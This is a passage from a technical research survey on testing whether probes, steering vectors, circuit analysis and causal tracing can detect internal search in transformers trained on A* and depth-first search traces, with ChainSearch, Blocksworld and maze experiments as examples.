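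Labels are best supported at the earliest checkpoints, where the model has only imitated the solver and a program can compare the model's steps with the solver's. A researcher can set a detector's threshold on these checkpoints and apply it unchanged to later ones. The results would show whether the detector's classification changes as training continues, but not whether the later classifications are correct.

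## Testing probes on trace-trained models

A probe for A*-style search should recover both the search state, including the open and closed lists, and the position that A* expands next. The solver's log supplies exact labels for all of these, at least on steps that pass a checker.

Another useful target is *reachability*, whether the current state can still lead to the goal. Suppose a Countdown player has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 5, which can still make 10. Multiplying 2 and 3 leaves 6 and 5, which can't, but the player has to try the combinations to find out. A program that tries every combination can label every state exactly.

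Reachability is a poor target in ordinary mazes because moves are reversible, so every position A* finds can reach the goal. Reachability is more informative in Countdown and Sokoban, where one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Phua and colleagues separate unsolvable states in which the solver has already exposed a contradiction from those that look fine and can only be identified by looking ahead. Researchers should score the two kinds separately, since a probe could recognise the first kind just by reading the contradiction.

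### Reading the text instead of the model

The main difficulty is that most of the search state follows from the trace, which the model has in its context. If A* creates each position only once, for example, a position is on the open list exactly when

(number of its `create` events) − (number of its `close` events) = 1.

A transformer can form such counts by averaging over earlier tokens, and a linear probe can do the subtraction, so the probe would find the open list even if the model did not use it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out the same problem with bracket sequences, where nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

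| Fact | How much the text gives away |
|---|---|
| List membership | Follows from counting events |
| g and h | Written in every event |
| f | Never written, but it is just g + h |
| Next position | Requires comparing the open positions, until the trace names it after `close` |
| Reachability in Countdown | Requires looking ahead, but how many numbers are left gives a hint |

The model may also not need to store a list of visited nodes, because it can recompute the list from the trace. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a two-layer construction for depth-first search that does this. One attention head looks up the current node's children and cancels any node that already appears in the trace. Another head supplies the option of going back, which the model takes only if no unvisited child is left. A probe could correctly find the visited nodes just after the first head, but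 altering them there would affect only the current step, because the next step reads the trace again.

### Controls for a successful probe

The most direct control is a probe that predicts the same labels from only the tokens of the problem and the trace, without any activations. This control tests Li and colleagues' condition for a *learned* model. They note that simple word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear models of geography and social structure. For A* traces, a linear function of the raw tokens would be too weak a comparison, so the control should also get event counts for each position, since a single attention layer could compute them.

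A second control is a model with the same architecture and random weights. Its layers still mix information between tokens, so a probe can often read something from them. If the probe does better on the trained model, training has made the fact easier to read. But the reason could be that the trained model carries more of the text forward, so this control can't replace the first.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on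 the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one is much better at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

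For maze traces, a control task could assign a fixed random label to each grid cell instead of each word. Shuffling every label independently would be a weaker control. No probe could beat chance on new traces with shuffled labels, so even a probe that relied on memorising cells would look good by comparison.

Probe tests also need to control for position in the trace, because the open list tends to grow and h tends to fall as a search goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position when testing probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue.

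The scores there are *AUROC* values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

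A probe may also compute some of the search state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) introduces interventions that separate meaning present in the activations from meaning that the probe works out from a record of the program's text. Similarly, a researcher could invent a false open list in which each position leaves the list two `close` events late. The text determines this list too, but a model trained on A* traces doesn't need it to predict the next token. If a probe learns the false list as easily as the real one, it is probably computing the lists itself.

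Backtracking traces often return to the same state by different routes, so they can also test whether a reachability probe gives the same output whenever the state is the same, as it should. Phua and colleagues show that the best choice between continuing and backtracking depends only on the state, yet standard transformers trained on full traces made different choices in identical states with different histories. They call this *history entanglement*. A reachability probe might have the same fault and respond to the number of earlier failures.

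Finally, researchers can probe for something the trace leaves out, such as the `close` events that Su and colleagues removed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) uses traces that record when A* adds an item to its queue but not when it removes one. The tokens-only control is still necessary because a quantity missing from the trace can be trivial to compute, as f is.

### ChainSearch

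In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on search traces to test whether a model internally represents whether its search is on the right track. Their task, ChainSearch, is a version of Countdown with six numbers and a target from 100 to 999. The player doesn't have to use every number, and every result must be a positive integer.

In the first example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The trace starts with 6 × 75 = 450, followed by BACK and the original numbers. Next come 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425, then SUCCESS and the full expression as the answer. Every move ends with the list of numbers still available, so the current state is always in the text. The trace doesn't include g, h or reachability.

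A modified A* produced these traces. Its g counts the operations so far, and its h combines rules of thumb from human players, such as preferring results close to the target. This h can overestimate how many operations remain, so the solver isn't guaranteed to find a shortest solution. Nwadike and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the trained model implements A* or stores alternative states. Their experiment therefore doesn't depend on premise 2, that a model writing such traces computes the algorithm's search state.

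The model has four layers and 3 million parameters. When the researchers trained it only on the solver's traces, it made arithmetic errors and repeated operations. They therefore trained it first on about 6.9 million randomly generated traces and then on 808,033 solver traces. The final model solved 71.1% of test problems, and 96.4% of its operations were legal. The researchers put all problems with the same target in the same data split, because these problems can have almost identical solutions.

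#### What the probes found

Nwadike and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both the reachability of the state that a move produced or restored and whether the model's final answer would be correct. They probed 41 places in the model, including every attention head, at several points in each move. They used 115,367 traces that the model had generated and held out 16,114 of them for testing.

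The AUROC for final-answer correctness was above chance early in the trace, dipped slightly, and then rose to about 0.94 by the end. There were 71 correct traces and 29 incorrect ones, and an AUROC of 0.94 means that the probe ranked the correct trace higher in about 94% of the possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. The curve was similar for traces with at most eight BACKs, so very long searches weren't the main cause of the rise.

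The score of 0.94 is less impressive than it seems, because by that point a reader can usually predict whether the answer will be right by checking whether the last result equals the target. The early scores are more interesting, but they could reflect the difficulty of the problem. For example, a target of 101 is easy to reach from 100 and 1. Nwadike and colleagues report no controls with a tokens-only probe, an untrained model or scrambled labels, so the results don't show how much information the activations add beyond what is in the text.

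They conclude that reachability is decodable too, but their AUROC curves cover only final-answer correctness. The reachability labels also need an independent check. The paper gives the state after 6 × 75 = 450 as an example of one that can't reach 425, but it can:

450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 450 − 25 = 425.

Perhaps only the illustration is wrong. If the labelling program made the same mistake, however, the labels wouldn't be exact.

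#### Steering with the same information

To test whether the model uses this information, Nwadike and colleagues tried to make its answers better by adding vectors to its activations. They derived the vectors in three ways:

- *Probe vector:* the weights of the linear probe.
- *Mean difference:* the average activation in positive cases minus the average in negative cases.
- *Direct optimisation:* a vector trained to make a correct final answer more probable, with the rest of the model frozen.

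The researchers chose settings on validation problems, then compared the model's answers with and without steering on the same 256 test problems. They highlight these results for attention heads.

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Probe vector, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering corrected at most five answers in any of these attention-head settings. It did so with direct optimisation, which changed eight answers, correcting five and making three wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, at least five of the eight would be corrections 36% of the time. The net gain of two answers is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to +2.9, so the test rules out a large benefit in that setting but not a small one.

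Other settings didn't help either. Choosing heads by how well they separated correct from incorrect cases worked no better than choosing them at random. Steering before every move changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

### Why decodable information may fail to steer

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the information. For reachability, the training traces give good reason to think so, because A* never checks whether a state is dead. In one printed trace, the target is 515 and the solver reaches a state containing 517 and 2. It writes BACK, tries other moves, and later returns to the same state to compute 517 − 2 = 515. BACK therefore doesn't mean that a state is dead, and training on these traces does little to make a model connect the two.

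The solver's heuristic h would be a better target for a probe than reachability, because it affects the search order and never appears in the trace. If a probe could find h, researchers could change its value for one state and see whether the model returned to that state earlier or later. Failure to steer the model with reachability is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned A*'s own quantities.

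Alternatively, the model may use the information in a nonlinear form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B from which a small nonlinear network could decode five families of factual concepts. A linear measure based on the model's own output scored zero for all five, and steering had no effect. Nwadike and colleagues also suggest looking at nonlinear structure, but they don't test this possibility. Because their linear probes succeeded, the model would have to hold a linear version of the information that it doesn't use as well as a nonlinear version that it does.

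The intervention may also have been too crude, because it uses the same vector for "correct" on every problem, while the right move depends on the numbers. At best, such a vector might make the model more careful or more willing to back up. Direct optimisation also trained the vector to improve the final answer after a trace the model had already written, but in the test the model had to write a new trace with the vector in place.

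A single vector may also miss other copies of the same information. Jiang studied small networks with known correct states, including some that track whether a string has an odd or even number of ones and others that track the order of three objects. Deleting the direction a probe had found reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on these two tasks. But a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy, so the deletion hadn't removed the information.

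Jiang then deleted directions one at a time, up to a limit of 100, until no linear probe could beat chance. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy on average. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%. Networks that had seemed not to use the information evidently depended on the directions that carried it. In one exception, 23 deletions brought the probe down to chance without hurting the network's performance, so the test can also give a negative result.

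These were deletions, while the ChainSearch experiments added vectors, but extra copies are a problem for both. If two parts of the activations encode that a state is reachable and steering changes only one, the model may rely on the other. ChainSearch also writes the current numbers after every move, so the model can recompute whatever it needs from the text.

Probe vectors have a problem of their own. Suppose one activation contains a signal plus noise, and another contains almost the same noise without the signal. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering with that probe would also change the second activation, which has nothing to do with the signal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general version. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within them, a standard linear probe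 points along

Σ⁻¹Δμ,

while the classes themselves differ along Δμ. This could explain why the probe vector did worst in ChainSearch, but it doesn't explain why the mean difference failed, since that vector is Δμ.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a partial remedy, which is to restrict a probe to directions in which a change has a large effect on later activations. The restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones, and their median accuracy was only slightly lower (90.4% versus 93.8%). Trying them on ChainSearch would help show whether steering fails because the intervention is too crude or because the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

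Steering can also do harm if the direction for correctness overlaps with directions the model needs for its work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar failure across 29 steering configurations in medical reasoning. The extra damage from repeated steering in ChainSearch is also consistent with this explanation.

For reachability, the most likely of these explanations seems to be that the model doesn't use the information, because the taught algorithm doesn't need it. For final-answer correctness, it seems at least as likely that the intervention was too crude. Neither result shows that probes fail to find search, since ChainSearch didn't probe for anything A* uses to make its choices.

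### Probes on models trained only on plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma2-9b, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on plans for two kinds of puzzle. In Blocksworld, an arm stacks and unstacks blocks, and in Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages. The plans contain actions but no record of a search, so these are answer-only models and a useful comparison for trace-trained models. Some learned from near-optimal plans, and others from random sequences of valid actions.

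The researchers took plans that the models had written, cut each one off at a random step, and added each possible next action in turn. They trained linear probes to predict whether the added action was valid and whether particular facts about the puzzle were true after it. Often more than 90% of the actions were invalid, so they used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the valid actions and raises few false alarms.

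The probes for valid actions scored close to a perfect 1 in the middle and upper layers. Scores for facts about the puzzle varied widely. Probes detected almost perfectly whether the arm was empty but were much less accurate at detecting which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of positive and negative labels may explain the difference.

Another possible explanation for the probes' best score, on whether the arm is empty, is that this fact is the easiest to read from the nearest text. The arm is always empty after the actions `put-down` and `stack`, and always full after `pick-up` and `unstack`. The probes read activations from the tokens of the latest action, so the action's name alone gives the answer. A block's position, however, may depend on a much earlier move. The study includes neither a tokens-only control, which would show how much of the result this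 explains, nor the same probes on Gemma before fine-tuning, which would show how much the models learned from the plans.

The models' output probabilities often disagreed with the probes. Models trained on random plans gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one in 80% of Blocksworld tests, compared with 9% for models trained on near-optimal plans, although the probes did well on both. A model that has learned to write the best plan should give a low probability to any other action, valid or not. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that the model is failing to use information it encodes, though Emami and colleagues take it as a sign that the models encode more than their output probabilities show.

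The mismatch between probe results and planning performance was clearer on harder puzzles, which had six to ten blocks instead of three to five. The models trained on random plans never reached the goal on these puzzles, yet the probes for valid actions still did well. Even a planner that doesn't search needs to know which actions are valid, and knowing this isn't enough to find a plan. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show a causal link between what the probes found and how the models plan. Their result would therefore be weak evidence of search even if the probes passed every control.

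### What a probe should pass first

Before a probe's verdict on another model counts as evidence of search, it should pass the following tests on models trained on A* traces:

1. **It beats the text on the hard steps.** When A* returns to an older position, the probe should identify that position before the trace names it. It should do so better than a tokens-only probe with event counts, and better than the same probe on an untrained model.
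2. **It follows the state.** It should give the same answer for the same state after different histories, and it should do much better on the real open list than on a false one with altered rules.
3. **It doesn't mistake the format for search.** On a swapped-trace model, it may find the open list of the imaginary maze. It should not report that the model is searching the maze in the prompt.
4. **Changing what it finds changes the search.** If an intervention makes one open position look better than another, the model should close that position next, and its plan should change whenever A*'s would. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect.
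5. **It works on new models.** The researcher should fix the method and the threshold in advance, then test them on independently trained models, including some that don't do the kind of search in question.

In the fourth test, the researcher should also fit a new probe to the altered activations. If the new probe can still decode the old ranking, an unchanged search isn't evidence against the original probe, because the intervention left that ranking in the activations.

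## Testing circuit analysis on trace-trained models

Circuit analysis gives more specific results than probing because it identifies what particular parts of a network do. To score those results, a researcher needs to know the correct circuit. Depth-first search is the easiest algorithm to start with, since each move takes only three operations: find the current node's neighbours, exclude the visited ones, and return to the parent if none are left.

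### A two-layer circuit for depth-first search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives weights for a two-layer transformer that carries out these operations. The prompt lists the graph's connections, each as a source token followed by a target token, and then the goal and the start. The model writes the nodes in the order it visits them, including every return to a parent. On the map of six towns, with roads taken in alphabetical order, the trace is S, A, C, A, D, G.

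The first layer copies information from each token to the next. The second token of the road from A to D then holds information about both towns, and each token in the trace holds information about the move that led to it.

The second layer has two attention heads that score the possible next towns:

- The *forward head* adds c₁ to every town that the current town has a road to. It also subtracts c₁ from a town for each time that town appears in the trace.
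- The *backtracking head* looks at earlier moves into and out of the current town. For each move in, it adds a smaller amount, c₂, to the town the move came from. For each move out, it subtracts c₂ from the town the move went to. A finished side trip cancels out, so only the parent keeps a score.

The network sets negative scores from either head to zero and then adds the two heads' scores. If the trace so far is S, A, C, A, the scores are as follows, ignoring small copying errors that the construction allows for.

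| Town | Forward head | Backtracking head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −c₁, set to 0 | c₂ | c₂ |
| A | −2c₁, set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | c₁ − c₁ = 0 | c₂ − c₂ = 0 | 0 |
| D | c₁ | 0 | c₁ |
| B and G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D has the highest score because c₁ is larger than c₂. If the model had already visited D as well, D's score would also cancel and the model would go back to S.

The same paper proves that one layer can't do this efficiently. It measures a layer's size as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. On dense graphs with N nodes, a single layer's size must grow at least as fast as N², while the two-layer circuit needs only about N log N. If a model works on large, dense graphs, an analysis that attributes the whole procedure to one narrow layer is therefore suspect.

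A researcher could install these weights in a transformer and check whether a circuit method identifies what each head does, as with compiled models. The test would be fairly easy because the second layer sums information from all the tokens it attends to. Standard attention takes a weighted average instead, so an ordinary transformer might need a different arrangement to make visited nodes cancel in long traces.

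### What the proof about training covers

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that training can find them, but only under narrow conditions. The first layer is fixed, and so is the information that each of the two heads in the second layer can write. Training adjusts only where those heads attend.

All the training examples use one graph, with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. A short chain leads to a hub with K dead-end neighbours, and the trace visits each neighbour in turn and returns to the hub. From a suitable starting point, the model's worst total loss on any graph with N nodes, after training for time t, is at most proportional to

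t^(−(N−1)/N).

The model therefore learns to search graphs that look nothing like its training example. It comes to prefer unvisited neighbours because the attention parameters that determine the forward score grow about twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as those for the backtracking score.

Even in this simplified setting, the training data and architecture do not guarantee that the circuit forms, because the starting weights also matter. If all the attention weights start out equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on a technical convention in the calculation.

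The experiments used graphs with 16 nodes and tested the model on 64,325 states from 300 random graphs. In most states, the current node has no connection back to its parent, and the model chose correctly in all of these from about t = 40. Where there is such a connection, it did so only from about t = 20,000. In these states the parent gets points from both heads and can outrank an unvisited neighbour. A checkpoint between those times would be a good test of circuit analysis, because the method should trace the errors to the overlap between the two heads.

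The proof doesn't cover a transformer whose weights are all randomly initialized and all trained. The models researchers train on search traces are of this kind and may learn a different circuit.

### Another circuit for the same algorithm

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different two-head circuit for depth-first search. The agent explores a tree that it can't see in advance, where each node has either k children or none. At each step, it receives the current node and a label for it (internal node, wrong leaf or goal), then goes up or takes one of the branches down. Repeating an action at the same node ends the attempt, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.

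The first head attends to the agent's earlier actions at the current node and lowers their scores. The second head attends to the labels, raising the score for "up" at a wrong leaf and lowering it at an internal node. Once the agent has tried every branch at a node, the first head has lowered all of their scores below the score for "up", so the agent moves up.

This circuit has no part that looks up the parent, because the environment determines where "up" leads. An analyst who expected the circuit from the previous construction would look for a parent-finding head and not find one, even though the agent performs depth-first search. Predicting a circuit requires knowing how the model receives and writes its moves, as well as which algorithm it runs.

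Yang and colleagues prove that the agent can learn this behaviour from the reward alone, without example searches. They train it in two stages, starting with trees one level deep. After the first stage, the agent avoids repeating actions and backs out of wrong leaves, but it usually fails to go up from an internal node after trying all its branches. Its success rate on trees of depth l is therefore at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). In the second stage, they use trees two levels deep and train only the weights that turn the first head's output into scores. The agent then almost always succeeds on trees up to a maximum depth fixed in advance.

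The agent from the end of the first stage would be useful for testing circuit analysis because the researchers know which behaviour it lacks and which weights later supply it. However, the design assigns one head to read actions and the other to read labels. Training determines how the heads use this information but can't swap or mix their roles, although it could in an ordinary transformer.

A variant of the circuit handles trees where the goal is more often down some branches than others. It uses preferences stored in its weights to try the more likely branches first. Finding learned preferences in a circuit therefore doesn't rule out search, since they may only set the order in which the model tries branches.

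### One move per pass

In both circuits, a forward pass chooses a single move, and the full search exists only in the trace or the record of the agent's actions. A method that looks for a full search inside one pass should therefore find none.

The rule is more complicated in deeper models. The look-ahead version of the depth-first circuit first checks whether any unvisited neighbour is within a certain distance of the goal and, if one is, moves to it. It does this by storing which nodes are reachable from each connection in the graph.

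With three layers, the check covers neighbours one step from the goal. On the map of six towns, B is one step from G and A is two. The model would therefore go from S to B, while plain depth-first search in alphabetical order would go to A. This difference appears in the trace, so a model trained to reproduce plain alphabetical traces would lose accuracy by acting on the check.

Together, the two constructions could test detectors of internal look-ahead. A detector should find none in the two-layer circuit and some in the deeper one. However, the deeper circuit lets tokens attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't, and the proof about training doesn't cover this circuit.

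### Path merging in answer-only models

Answer-only models have to do all their work before the first token of the answer, so a correct analysis of them should find something different from what it finds in trace-trained models. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports such an analysis of small transformers trained to name the next node on a route to a goal. The models had six layers, with one attention head per layer.

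The method reconstructs a separate circuit for each problem:

1. It changes each attention weight in the last layer, either to zero or to a large value, and marks the ones that noticeably lower the raw score of the model's original answer.
2. It repeats this for earlier layers, also marking weights that affect the important attention in the last layer.
3. For each marked weight, it alters the input one node label or position at a time to find out what information the attention depends on.
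4. It works up from the first layer and keeps an operation only if earlier operations can supply that information and its result can reach the answer.

The resulting circuits merge paths. The activations for each node store a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. If node 1 has the set {1, 2, 3} and node 3 has {3, 4, 5}, one merge gives node 1 the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The sets can double in size at every layer.

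In path merging, these models build sets for all the nodes in parallel, including nodes that have nothing to do with the route. This differs from depth-first search and from breadth-first search, which moves outward from the start one step at a time. It still seems reasonable to call path merging internal search, because the model has to pick a neighbour from which it can reach the goal. But a method that matches each layer to one step of a textbook algorithm, as Eberle and colleagues' comparison did, would probably miss it.

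The researchers ran the reconstruction on 2,000 problems and found path merging in almost all the problems they checked on the trained models, but not in a model with random weights. The random model is a weak control because it doesn't test whether the method would reject path merging in a model that uses another algorithm. The method also discards operations that don't fit the proposed explanation, so those operations can't count as evidence against it. The paper acknowledges that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

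The method's first step would probably miss part of the depth-first circuit. When the trace is S, A, C, A, the forward head gives D a score of c₁ and cancels the score of C. If a researcher cuts the attention to C in the trace, C's score rises to c₁ and ties with D's. The model might then revisit C, but D's raw score hasn't changed. A researcher who looks only for drops in the original answer's score would conclude that the attention to C is unimportant, and would miss the step that excludes visited nodes. Comparing the answer's score with the scores of other candidate nodes would avoid this.

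Other researchers found a different circuit in transformers trained to find paths in trees. It starts at the goal and moves up the tree from child to parent, one step per layer. So even answer-only models trained on similar tasks can learn different mechanisms.

### Depth-first traces with a possible shortcut

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also includes an experiment with depth-first traces. The model receives a graph and the nodes visited so far, and predicts the next node. Three-layer models succeeded at every graph size tried, which suggests that the number of layers needn't grow with the graph. Making the model bigger didn't reduce the total computation needed for training.

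These traces list each node only once, when the search first reaches it. On the map of six towns, the trace would be S, A, C, D, G, without the return to A between C and D. After reaching C, the model has to find the most recent town that still has an unvisited neighbour and jump to that neighbour. The two-layer circuit described above doesn't do this, because its backtracking head only finds the parent. A researcher would have to work out a new prediction for this format before analysing the models.

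The training problems also seem to allow a shortcut. To control how far back the model must jump, the generator splits the graph into two parts. The search starts at a node in the first part and has already visited everything in the second, so the correct next node is always an unvisited neighbour of the start. A model could learn to look up the start's neighbours and exclude the visited ones, without working out which recent node still has branches to explore.

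On the map, depth-first search goes to D after S, A, C, but a model using the shortcut would go to B. The reported scaling tests used problems from the same generator, so they wouldn't show which rule the model uses. A circuit analysis could, by checking whether the model looks up neighbours of the first node in the trace or of the most recent suitable one.

Position may also matter. A seven-layer model was unreliable on long jumps when training rarely included them, but it did better after the researchers added random amounts of padding between the visited nodes. The padding changes where nodes appear in the input but not which node comes next, so the original model had probably learned something that depended on particular positions. A circuit that explains how it makes short jumps may therefore not apply to long ones.

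### Causal tracing in models with written steps

Causal tracing is used to find the activations that matter most to an answer. In its usual form, a researcher corrupts the input, restores one activation at a time to its value from a normal run, and measures how far this recovers the original answer.

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 12-layer transformers that they had trained from scratch, some to write intermediate steps and some to give only answers. The tasks used facts about invented entities, and none was a graph search. In one task, the model had to say which of three entities had the highest value, and models trained to write intermediate steps listed the three values first.

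In answer-only models, the activations that mattered most for comparing and sorting entities were in layers 1 to 7. Models with written steps showed no clear pattern on these tasks. On a third task, following a chain of relations from one entity to another, the model with written steps showed a clear serial pattern in its middle and upper layers. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that written steps lead a model to adopt the right computational structure for each task.

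The unclear pattern may have a simpler, though partial, explanation. When comparing values, the model can use either the values it has just written or the facts it memorised in training, so no single activation may be essential. It had no such alternative on relation chains, since the answer-only model got none of them right on new entities. But memorised facts alone were evidently not much of an alternative for sorting three entities either, since the answer-only model reached only 18% on new entities, compared with 92% for the model with written steps.

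A circuit that writes correct steps may not be enough to produce the answer. In one task from the same study, the model had to find the only entity that met several conditions. It listed the candidates for each condition with 100% accuracy but named the right entity in only 1% of cases. For a maze model, researchers would likewise need to study the circuit that reads the plan from the trace separately from the one that writes the trace.

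A researcher could start validating causal tracing for search by applying it to the two-layer depth-first circuit. When the model is at A and about to move to D, the method should identify the road from A to D, the current town and the earlier visit to C. If researchers could build a reciting model, which would give the same answer without its trace, it would be a useful negative example. Causal tracing should show that its answer doesn't depend on the written steps.

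Early checkpoints might provide something close. Pengmei and colleagues found that models went through a phase of giving correct answers with wrong steps before the two became consistent. If causal tracing works, it should show the answer depending more on the written steps as the steps and answers become more consistent.

### Attention as a measure of strategy

*The Depth Ceiling* uses a simpler measure for its small answer-only transformer. On a star graph with k branches, it calculates what fraction of the final token's attention to the graph's connections goes to those on the correct branch. Equal attention to every branch would give 1/k.

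The paper calls this the *backtracking ratio*, using "backtracking" to mean tracing the route back from the goal, not returning from a dead end. When the model failed on graphs with branches of length four, the ratios were 0.34, 0.25 and 0.20 for three, four and five branches, almost exactly 1/k for k branches. When it solved graphs with three or more branches of length three, the ratios were much higher. The researchers take this as a sign that successful models trace back from the goal.

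High attention to the correct branch doesn't show the direction of the search, because the ratio adds up attention across all layers. A model that searched forward and then focused on the branch it had found would also have a high ratio. The paper's attention maps, in which successful models follow the route backward, are better evidence of direction.

Attention weights can also be misleading about where information comes from. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports cases where a token attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from that one. A ratio based on strong attention would identify the wrong source.

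With only two branches, the ratio was close to one half whether or not the model solved the problem. *The Depth Ceiling* attributes this to the model's ability to check one branch and choose the other if it doesn't find the goal there. That may be right, but the ratio can't distinguish this strategy from blind guessing.

The paper's other models could help validate the measure. Some learned to write out the route back from the goal and solved graphs with branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates. If attention tracks the strategy in these models, it should move one connection along the correct branch for each node written.

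The researchers then used Deng and colleagues' method to remove the written steps gradually. The small transformer learned to solve two-branch graphs with up to six steps this way. If it still traces back internally, its ratio should be well above one half, which would show that the measure can detect tracing back in two-branch graphs. A ratio near one half could mean either that the model had changed its strategy or that the measure had failed to detect tracing back.

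### An ablation experiment for A*

No one appears to have published a circuit-level reconstruction of a model trained on A* traces. The most informative experiment would be to predict which attention heads carry out each part of A*, disable them, and check whether the expected step of the trace goes wrong. Stechly and colleagues' error categories already cover most of the errors this experiment would predict.

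| Predicted job | What should go wrong without it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Find cells next to the position just closed | The trace creates cells that aren't next to it | "Invalid neighbour" |
| Check for walls | The trace explores walls | "Wall exploration" |
| Track the open list | The trace closes positions that aren't on the list | "Not in open list" or "already closed" |
| Compare f values | The trace closes an open position that doesn't have the lowest f | Comparison with the choices A* could have made |
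| Find the route in the finished trace | The plan doesn't follow from the trace | "Trace–plan mismatch" |

Lehnert and colleagues' models trained on deterministic A* would be the best to start with, because they usually reproduce the algorithm exactly. The researcher would use one set of mazes to hypothesize what each attention head does, write down the predictions, and test them on another set. Each test should begin from a correct partial trace, so that an early mistake doesn't cause later ones.

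Setting a head's output to zero could disrupt the whole network and produce errors of every kind. A gentler method is to replace the output with one from the same head at a similar step in another maze. If the prediction is right, one kind of error should become much more common while the others barely change. Disabling randomly chosen heads should not have this effect.

The choice of step matters most when testing the comparison of f values. Because grid mazes allow the shortcut, disabling the comparison might change nothing while A* keeps finding new positions closer to the goal. The clearest test is a step where A* returns to an older position.

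A lack of effect on those steps wouldn't be conclusive either. Several heads may do the same job, so the researcher should also disable them in groups. Part of the comparison may also happen in the computation between attention layers, which an analysis of heads alone would miss. The mechanism that tracks the open list may be especially hard to locate, since the model has to gather the list from the whole trace. Phua and colleagues describe this problem of scattered retrieval.

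Swapped-trace models provide a further check. Their traces describe an imaginary maze, so disabling the heads that read the real maze's walls should damage the plan and leave the trace mostly intact. In a model trained on correct traces, disabling those heads should damage both.

Finally, the researcher could disable the comparison for one step, restore it, and let the model finish. If the altered choice leads the search to a different route, the plan should follow that route. If the model still gives its original plan, it probably doesn't take its answer from the trace, even if the researcher has accurately identified the heads that write the trace.

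## Testing behavioural methods on trace-trained models

Unlike circuit analysis, behavioural tests need no access to a model's internals, but a model can appear to search without doing so. A behavioural sign of search is useful only if it appears in models that follow a search algorithm's rules and not in models that only imitate its style.

Researchers can test behavioural methods by comparing models trained on correct traces with models trained on swapped traces. Both write convincing A* text, but only the models trained on correct traces write about the maze they were given.

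### More steps on harder problems

A search algorithm takes more steps when a problem has more dead ends, while lookup takes roughly the same amount of work every time. A model that writes longer traces for harder problems might therefore be searching.

Stechly and colleagues tested this idea on their maze models. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of A*'s trace and compared it with the length of the model's trace. The rank correlation measures how similarly the two lengths order the mazes, and the ordinary correlation measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. For both, 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

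| Model | Test mazes | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | All five kinds | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Searchformer-style | All five kinds | 0.51 | 0.20 |

A few extremely long traces could explain the gap between the rank correlation of 0.98 and the ordinary correlation of 0.40. Suppose A*'s traces averaged 2,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and 99% of the model's traces had exactly the right length while 1% ran to the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. The rank correlation would still be 0.98, but the ordinary correlation would drop to about 0.3.

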